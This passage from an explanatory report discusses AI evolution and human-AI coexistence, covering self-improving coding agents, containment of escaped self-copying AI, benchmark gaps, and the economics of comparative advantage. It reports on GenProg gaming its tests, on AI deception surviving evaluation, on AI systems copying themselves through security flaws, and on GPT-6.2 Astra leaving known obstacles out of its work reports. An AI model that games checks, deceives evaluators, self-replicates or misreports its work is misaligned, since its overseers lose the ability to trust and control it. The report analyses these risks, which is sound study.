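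After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Twice, an ancestor of the best agent scored worse than its parent, so a process that kept only improvements would have discarded that line. When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent make the modifications, progress soon slowed.

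This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but people control it. Boudry stresses that benchmarks chosen by humans largely determine which agents have offspring. He borrows a comparison from the chatbot Claude, which likened the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria exposed to antibiotics. Zhang and colleagues' description supports him, since the agents could not change how the system picked parents or maintained the archive, and they ran in isolation with strict time limits. The language model stayed the same throughout, so only the tools and working methods around it evolved.

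Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that successors can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another program, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. In both cases people still choose the goal, but they fix less of the process in advance.

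Even when researchers choose the test and completely control which programs reproduce, they can get results they do not want. *The Artificial Life Lesson* describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it. When researchers asked it to fix a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which passed because the test only checked that nothing was out of order. In another experiment, a program had to match a correct answer stored in a file, and GenProg produced one that deleted the file. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations, though they have found no harmful behaviour in their agents so far.

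Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check five properties that together could let an AI system evolve. Applied to the cases above, and to a typical computer worm, their questions give roughly these answers:

| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Typical worm | Commercial AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What makes the copies? | The programs themselves | A fixed outer program | The worm itself | The company |
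| What do copies inherit? | Instructions | The agent's code | The worm's code | The model's parameters |
| Where does variation come from? | Random mutation | Agents' edits to their own code | Usually nowhere | Developers and users |
| What decides success? | Fast copying in limited memory | Coding benchmarks | Vulnerable computers | Tests, sales and regulation |
| Can it reach the outside world? | No | Barely | Yes | Often |

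Each of these lacks something needed for evolution in the wild. But an agent with internet access that could copy and rewrite itself would have all five properties.

### Many breeders or none

The company that develops a commercial model is not always the only one selecting among its versions. Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, when hobbyists, customers and competitors all do some of the selecting. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then prefer versions that keep users hooked or evade filters, and hostile groups may prefer versions that are better at attacking.

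Boudry replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, and because they wanted different things, they produced many different breeds. Having many breeders should therefore make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. When criminals breed a harmful AI, he blames the criminals rather than blind evolution.

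He is right about the difference, and his point about variety is a good answer to the claim that all AI systems must end up alike. But variety protects people only where breeders want different things. Nearly all of them want an agent that finishes its task, so persistence could spread everywhere even if no other trait did. Having many breeders also makes it harder to end a dangerous line. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, whereas a company can withdraw one that runs only on its own computers.

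### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues contrast cattle bred for milk with AI bred for intelligence, but they leave out dogs, which breeders have selected directly for controllability. In sheepdogs, breeders have combined obedience with cleverness, although no breeder has had to judge an animal cleverer than himself.

Boudry put his case to the journal in a commentary, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, they say that people can judge complex AI systems only by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In a hypothetical case where a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Ten million tasks would produce about a hundred disasters.

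Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a dog that unexpectedly turns vicious is a single dog, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same hidden flaw, and the same unusual situation could trigger it in many places at once.

Deception makes outward behaviour an even less reliable guide. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI might hide its selfishness to pass selection. They answer that this presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That is true, but any evolutionary explanation starts from existing variation, and a slight selfish tendency could come from human writing or a flaw in training. Their argument is stronger on whether selfishness would spread. If selfish and docile systems behave identically in tests, the tests favour neither,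 and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. Concealment would let a selfish tendency survive, but the tendency would spread only if it also helped with something that people reward.

Boudry adds in his reply to the trio that a language model in use gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on deception. This may be too strong, since a version that convinces its evaluators, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to reach the market, which can affect how many copies exist. He counters that developers retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, which makes deception a disadvantage, though how much of one depends on how much deception they catch.

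### What containment selects for

Müller and colleagues similarly warn that any imperfect attempt to remove escaped AI systems that copy themselves would favour those best at evading removal. In the same way, antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose there are 10,000 escaped copies, of which 100 are good at hiding. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and the survivors double before the next sweep. The first sweep leaves 99 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. The second leaves about two ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. The population has shrunk by more than 99%, but nearly all the remaining copies are good at hiding, and further sweeps of the same kind would never get rid of them.

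The antibiotic analogy is correct, but it does not mean containment is useless. The hidden copies survive only because they double between sweeps, and defenders who removed three-quarters of them each time would soon win. The argument also requires copies to differ in ways they pass on. If they were identical, a sweep would leave the survivors no better at hiding than before. Because computers copy software so accurately, random errors would produce little variety, and the systems would have to rewrite themselves.

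Boudry accepts the analogy and expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through deliberate release. One of his readers points out that they would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because breeders once selected for those traits. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep much of their training, at least for the first generations.

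The two sides differ on how soon this could happen. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. They had also asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI systems have had none. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people knew how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

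The trio want complete, central human control over AI reproduction, which is probably impossible for models that people have already downloaded. Rana and Singh propose more practical limits for powerful agents, which could not rent computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would keep records of each version's ancestry and be able to revoke any version. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

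### Viruses and parasites

Boudry doubts that feral AI would end the world if it appeared. He compares it most closely to computer viruses, some of which change their own code to escape detection, yet defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. A commenter on Boudry's site calls viruses a decades-long natural experiment in software that spreads itself. He also points to biology, where parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey.

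Computer viruses have a long record without a catastrophe, which is reassuring about the kind of software that has existed so far. But Boudry and Friederich themselves classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution, because they copy themselves without mutating. Hackers have to write most of the improvements, so the record is weaker evidence about programs that could improve themselves. Defenders would have AI too, as Boudry stresses, and "docile" AI systems could hunt down the feral ones. That seems likely to help if the defenders' systems are at least as capable and remain on their side.

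Parasites are a less convincing comparison. A parasite that depends on one host species usually dies out if that species does, so the parasites we see today are mostly ones that have not destroyed their hosts. A parasite with several host species can more easily survive the loss of one, and a fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has probably wiped out dozens of species. Feral AI would depend on people for as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers, which is a reason to expect it not to exterminate them for now, though a parasite can do enormous harm without exterminating its hosts.

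Boudry mentions one important exception to his rule, the human hunters who drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks this exception does not apply to AI, because those animals had no clever allies, while humans would have the help of domesticated AI.

### One individual instead of two species

Everyone in this exchange treats humans and AI as separate populations. Rainey (2023) suggests in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the two could instead become parts of one evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Separate organisms have combined in this way before. The complex cells of plants and animals come from a union of two microbes, and single cells later joined to form bodies. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of such transitions, but he fears one in which AI replaces or dominates humans.

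For selection to act on a human and an AI together, their partnership must affect how many children people have, and the children must inherit it. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, points out that AI could be passed on as easily as genes if parents' devices copied their algorithms to their children's devices. Suppose one family's AI helped its members stay healthy and raise more children, and each child received a copy. That combination of genes and software would become more common over the generations. Social customs could provide this inheritance from outside, which Rainey calls scaffolding, so the pair would not have to evolve it. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise argues that humans' and AI's growing dependence on each other could lead selection to act on them collectively.

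Current AI systems do not fit this description. Companies sell the same model to millions of unrelated people, and children do not inherit their parents' assistants. A company might also replace its model dozens of times in one human generation, so the company's decisions would shape the AI far more than family inheritance could. People could quite easily arrange what Rainey describes, but there is little sign that they are doing so.

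His idea nevertheless weakens the claim that humans and machines are separate species. That metaphor assumes that one lineage can flourish while the other declines. An AI that copied itself across the internet would be a separate lineage in this sense, but not one that could pass only from parents to children, because it would die out if the family did. Whether AI is separate therefore depends on how it reproduces, which people can still influence, rather than on its being a machine.

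Joining with AI might not be good for people, though. Selection would favour partnerships that left more descendants, even if they made the people in them unhappy or dependent. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from microbes that joined other cells. They now exist in vast numbers but can no longer live on their own.

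## Whether the strengths that set humans apart will last

People will be in a stronger position, whether they compete with AI systems or depend on them, if they can still do things that machines cannot. The abilities most often cited as lasting human strengths are learning a new task from a few examples, learning a language from as little as a child hears, physical skill, and judgement in open-ended research. Researchers have recently tested machines on all four. Where machines do worse than people, the cause could be a lasting constraint on how they learn or just what developers have trained them to do so far.

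### Learning a new task from a few examples

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the player has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one puzzle in which the player must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

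For years this looked like a real limit on language models. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000 times between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores on the first version stayed around 34%. Then, in a preview in late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used about $20,000 of computing per puzzle.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles that combine several rules. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. On the puzzles they kept, people correctly solved 66% of the grids they attempted. The best AI score in May 2025 was 3.0%, which could have been luck. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%, and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports 31.53% for that winner combined with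 their own program. Competition entries run on limited hardware, so they are a poor guide to the largest commercial models. By March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, cited progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that modern models excel at reasoning.

Some of this progress may have come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes leading models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. In its test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched colours to ARC's code numbers, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained the codes. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a tiny model trained only on ARC data solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the first version, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

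ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score measures how few moves a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h moves and the AI system takes a moves, its score for that level is

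(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that needs twice as many moves as people therefore scores 25%, and later levels count for more. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Because testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of moves, any level it finishes is worth at least 4%. A score of 0.50% therefore means that it finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance.

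The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that every person can. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The human move counts also come only from players who completed the level. A system that scored 100% would therefore do much better than the average visitor to the testing centre.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

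In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
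| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down for its next turn. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness.

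The higher figure may be fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while the Standard harness discards everything the model did not write down. The harness also explains only part of the improvement. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same kind of memory roughly tripled Sol's results. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, still far below what Astra scored with notes alone.

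With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI systems able to finish the games would still need many more moves than people, and that this gap would last. It now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

So probably no lasting constraint prevents machines from learning small, closed games quickly. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on similar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls the robustness of its ability the key question. He was impressed but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also says the games are far simpler than the real world, with fixed rules and definite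 goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Learning from as little as a child hears

Astra learned each game quickly, but only after training on an enormous amount of data. Children learn to talk from far less. According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), a child hears or reads roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years of life and roughly 100 million by the age of 12. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on thousands of times more text than that.

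Since 2023, researchers have tried to close this gap through the BabyLM Challenge, in which contestants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the aims are to make training cheaper and to find out what allows children to learn so efficiently. But *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on computing power. A model in the larger category can therefore process a billion words, counting repeats, while a child hears most sentences once.

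One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. This is a narrow test of language, because passing it doesn't require any knowledge of what a cat is.

*Baby Scale* (2026) suggests that this distinction matters. Its models learned from transcripts of videos that recorded what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificially generated text. Results also varied substantially depending on which child's transcripts a model learned from.

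Part of the explanation may be that a transcript leaves out most of what a child experiences. A child who hears "put it in there" can see the ball and the box, but a model gets only the words. If so, developers could fill this gap in the training data with video and sound. The way adults talk to children is probably not the full explanation, because *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that training on such speech did not consistently help models learn the grammar of English, French or German. Children may also have useful biases from evolution, as Griffiths argues, in which case developers would have to find and build in something similar.

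One study of fleeting memory gave language models a memory that fades as a person's does, and they learned language better from the same small amount of text. But they became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so copying this human limit did not make them more humanlike in every way.

Of the four gaps, this one is the most likely to be a real difference in how people and machines learn. The BabyLM challenge is now in its fourth year, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a category covering English, Dutch and Chinese. But this difference may give people little practical advantage except where data are scarce, because a model that needed far more text than a child to learn English can still learn a new game from a few minutes' worth of moves.

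### Physical skill

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills effortless, so they mistake them for simple ones.

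A recent experiment at Anthropic resembles the paradox on a small scale. Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026) relays the company's summary of a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The model worked about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older Claude, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

Robots do much better at repetitive work in places their makers know. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a factory task, but a household chore may need many such actions in a row. A robot that had a 96% chance of success at each step and could not recover from a mistake would finish a 20-step chore only about 44% of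 the time.

Homes also differ from one another. The company Physical Intelligence showed in April 2025 that its robots could clean kitchens they had never seen in training, so at least some skills carry over to new places. That December, however, VLA-Arena, a set of 170 robot tasks, found that current models tended to memorise rather than generalise. A large set of tasks gives a better idea than a demonstration of how often a robot will succeed.

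In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated and real robots, including a robotic arm and a four-legged robot, to find out which part of physical skill the models lack. The models sometimes commanded the motors directly and sometimes gave higher-level instructions. A model that succeeded only with higher-level instructions would have a reasonable plan but lack fine control, which a separate program trained for movement could supply.

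Physical practice has some constraints that writing and coding do not. A robot cannot make a thousand attempts in a second, its parts wear out, and there is no record of touch and movement comparable to all the text on the internet. Engineers can partly get around these limits with simulations or many robots at once. In *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, AI coding agents devised training methods for robots, tried them on several machines in parallel and kept whatever raised the success rate. The system reset each task and checked the result automatically. That works for zip ties, but it is harder to check automatically whether a robot has tidied a child's bedroom properly. Physical skill will probably remain a human strength for longer than quick learning in games did, but these results give no reason to think it will be permanent.

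### Judgement in open-ended research

Research judgement includes choosing a promising idea, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to start again. It is difficult to test because there is no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested it with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of each paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded what the agents wrote as if reviewing it for the conference.

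The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing for experiments, and full access to the web. They did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

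The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method would work. Both used less than half of their budget for running the model, although they could see how much was left.

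The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance through about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the experiments. The reviewer mixed serious objections with many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

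Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But one of the agents' papers had no figures in its main text, and both broke the conference's page limit, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures. The result also agrees with METR's finding that models could not design useful new tests of AI.

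This gap could easily result from training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics has such feedback, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. But an expert may need days to judge whether a research project was worth doing, which is far too slow for training a model on thousands of attempts.

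If AI reviewers could judge research reliably, developers could use them to provide that feedback, and the gap might close quickly. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether their AI reviewers judged well. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Do the gaps close, or do the tests miss them?

One reading of this evidence is that gaps close soon after researchers measure them. It took five years for an AI system to do well on the first ARC-AGI test, but less than six months for the best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3 to rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Experts have also underestimated some AI abilities. Before the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would happen, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they could not resolve. No one who now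 calls an ability uniquely human can point to a long record of such predictions coming true.

The other reading is that tests measure only abilities that can be clearly scored, and developers can train a system to improve a clear score. Judgement about what is worth doing, or the ability to cope with a situation nobody planned for, may improve much more slowly without anyone noticing. The way researchers choose tests also exaggerates the trend. Chollet's team looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so scores on each new version start near zero and can hardly fall.

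A clear score does seem to explain which gaps have closed. Machines caught up fastest in games with definite goals, and they improved at robot tasks that a program could check. They still lag in research that only an expert can grade. The remaining gaps could close too, because developers keep finding ways to score things that only people could judge before. Astra's result is also hard to explain as practice for the test, because the private games were unlike the public ones. Any human strength with a clear measure of success may disappear within a few years, while strengths without one will probably last longer, though nobody can estimate well how long.

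Future results could shift the balance between these readings:

| Ability | Evidence that the gap is closing | Evidence that tests miss something lasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning new tasks | Models do well on a completely new kind of test on the day researchers reveal it | Scores fall back to near zero each time the format changes |
| Learning from little data | A model trained on 100 million words knows as much about meaning and everyday life as a 12-year-old | Models match children at grammar but not meaning, even after training on video and sound |
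| Physical skill | A robot does a full day of chores in unfamiliar homes without help | Robots become nearly perfect in factories but keep failing in new homes |
| Research judgement | Experts accept an agent's paper without knowing who wrote it | Newer agents finish the engineering faster and get the same rejections |

The research question may be the first to get an answer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and companies have since released stronger ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, so graders would need to check its experiments as well as the paper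 it writes.

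## Whether different strengths let humans and machines live side by side

People may keep some abilities that machines lack and still compete with them. Lions and hyenas have different strengths, but they fight over the same carcasses. To conclude that humans and machines won't be rivals, we would also have to know what each side needs, what they can offer each other, and whether they do better together than apart.

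### Niches and competitive exclusion

A species' niche is the way it supports itself, including what it eats, where and when. If two species depend on the same limited resource, the one that uses it even slightly better will eventually crowd out the other, which either dies out or moves to a different niche. Ecologists call this the competitive exclusion principle. It seems to favour the optimists, because it applies only to species that share a niche. Optimists who compare humans and machines to species with separate niches are claiming that each can support itself without taking what the other needs.

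Most competitors overlap only partly, though, and then numbers matter as well as niches. The Lotka–Volterra competition model tracks the numbers of two species, N1 and N2. Each has a carrying capacity, K1 or K2, which is the number that the habitat would support if the other species were absent. The overlap, a12, is how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one extra member of species 1. An overlap of 0 means that species 2 takes nothing species 1 needs, and an overlap of 1 means that it takes as much per head as species 1 does. Species 1 grows at the rate

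r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2)/K1)

where r1 is how fast it multiplies when it has plenty of room. Species 2 follows the same equation with the labels swapped.

Suppose species 2 has filled the habitat, so that N2 equals K2, and only a few members of species 1 remain. Species 1 can recover only if the bracket is positive, which requires

K1 > a12 × K2.

With K1 at 100 and both overlaps at 0.5, the two populations settle at these numbers:

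| K2 | Species 1 | Species 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 33 | 133 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 |

The overlap is the same in every row. Species 1 dies out in the last row because the habitat supports so many of its competitors. To survive there, it would need an overlap below one third. With an overlap of 0.1, it could survive a K2 of nearly 1,000, and with no overlap, species 2 could not threaten it.

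Being different from machines therefore helps protect people, but a difference large enough to protect them from a few machines might be too small when there are many. The carrying capacity for AI corresponds loosely to the number of systems the world's chips and power stations can run, which companies are working to raise.

This model is only an illustration. AI systems don't multiply until they run out of food, because their owners decide how many to run, and people can pass laws about it. The model also leaves out any help the two sides give each other. AI that found better crops or cheaper energy would raise the carrying capacity for humans, and if each additional machine helped people more than it harmed them, the overlap would be negative. The model also assumes two separate populations, which would stop being true if humans and AI merged into one evolutionary individual, as Rainey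 suggests.

### What people and machines both need

People need food, water, land and energy, while AI systems need chips, electricity, cooling and land for data centres. Two species of plankton can share the same water if a lack of nitrogen limits one and a lack of phosphorus limits the other. Humans and AI might similarly coexist if a shortage of chips limited AI long before it took much of anything else, since people can live without the most advanced chips.

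Humans and machines would find it harder to avoid competing for electricity and land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would use as much power as ten million human bodies. People get their energy from food, but growing and storing food also takes energy at nearly every stage, from making fertiliser to running refrigerators. A field of solar panels also takes up land that could have grown crops. Competition for electricity and land would therefore raise prices.

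The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expects machines to become much smarter than people but doubts that they will take much notice of humans. In an interview published as BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are interested mainly in those similar to themselves, because they can compete or collaborate with them. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs, so superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another. He gives a more practical reason in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. He expects AIs to spread into space because most resources lie beyond the thin layer of the earth that supports life.

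A lack of interest protects the weaker party only if the stronger one has no use for the place where it lives. People are not very interested in frogs, but they still drain ponds to build roads. Schmidhuber's point about space addresses this problem better, since a machine that could mine asteroids would need less farmland. But AI would have to start on Earth, using its factories and power stations, and this report is about that early stage. Schmidhuber was less relaxed in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he expected many users to give self-improving AIs goals that partly conflict with human ones. He thought physics and the availability of resources would eventually decide which goals prevailed.

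### Comparative advantage

Animals that share a habitat rarely trade, but people and the owners of machines can. Economists have known for two centuries that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything. The benefit comes from comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would.

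The economics writer Noah Smith applied the idea of comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI one day beats them at every task. One of his examples is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires him anyway, because an hour of the venture capitalist's time is worth more when spent on deals.

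In a hypothetical example of this with AI, a person can produce 2 units of care or 1 unit of research in an hour, while an AI can produce 20 units of care or 100 of research. The AI gives up 5 units of research for each unit of care it provides, and the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in care, despite being ten times slower at it. An hour of the person's care frees six minutes of the AI's time, enough for 10 units of research. Both sides gain if the AI's owner gives the person between 1 and 10 units of research for that hour.

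This works only while AI time is scarce. If the owner had an idle AI, using it for care would cost no research. The price of an AI hour therefore limits what the person can earn:

highest hourly wage = (2/20) × price of an AI hour.

If research sells for $1 a unit and every AI is busy, an AI hour is worth $100, care sells for $5 a unit, and the person earns $10 an hour. If companies then build so many AIs that an AI hour costs only $1, care sells for $0.05 a unit and the person earns $0.10 an hour. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

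A wage of $0.10 an hour still buys two units of care, just as $10 did before, because the price of care has fallen as far as the wage. But the price of food or rent may not fall nearly as far, because these depend on land and energy, which AI cannot simply produce more of. A ten-hour day would pay $1, enough for twenty units of care but perhaps not for a meal. Whether people could live on their comparative advantage therefore depends on the same shared resources as in the ecological model.

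Smith's readers objected that computing would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he stands by his original answer that it would still matter however abundant computing became. He argues that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value of what an AI hour could produce elsewhere therefore keeps rising. He is right that an AI hour has an opportunity cost as long as the supply is limited. But when suppliers can build more, competition tends to push the price of an AI hour down towards the cost of providing another one. High human wages therefore require supply to keep lagging behind demand. Smith thinks it might, because chips are so hard to make. By a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

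Formal models mostly make wages depend on the cost of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises one by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. Wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of the economy approaches zero. Wages need not be tiny, because a fixed wage becomes a smaller share as the economy grows. The paper then drops the assumption that all tasks are equally costly to automate. If essential physical tasks need far more computing than is available, people may go on doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a larger share.

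*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy of firms in which some people do specialised work and others coordinate it. When AI enters, all fourteen humans in the model keep working, but specialists' wages fall by about 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' by about 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. People remain worth hiring because they accept wages that reflect their productivity relative to AI, which they do only while work pays better than their alternatives. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while most of them lost their jobs or earned a fraction of today's pay.

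### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them when motor vehicles arrived. Smith thinks they lost out because they needed scarce resources, mainly urban land for stables and people's time to look after them, which became more valuable in other uses. He thinks humans could lose out over energy in the same way. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. Markets have sometimes moved resources away from people who needed them. Smith cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and households sometimes run short, and the famines of late nineteenth-century India, which cash-crop farming is thought to have made worse.

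People can lose their jobs to AI even while AI time is expensive, if both need the same input. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that most work uses up something valuable besides the worker's time, and that an AI may get more out of it. Suppose the work in the care example also needs a room that rents for $15 an hour, and an AI hour costs $100. The AI provides 20 units of care in that hour for $115, or $5.75 a unit. A person provides two units in the same hour, which sell for $11.50 at that price. The room still costs $15, so the employer loses $3.50 before paying any wage.

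The person could look for work that doesn't tie up anything so valuable. But *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* adds that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and that the available jobs may change faster than people can retrain. Smith also worries about retraining. He imagines doctors losing their work to AI and becoming worth employing again ten years later, after the medical schools have shrunk.

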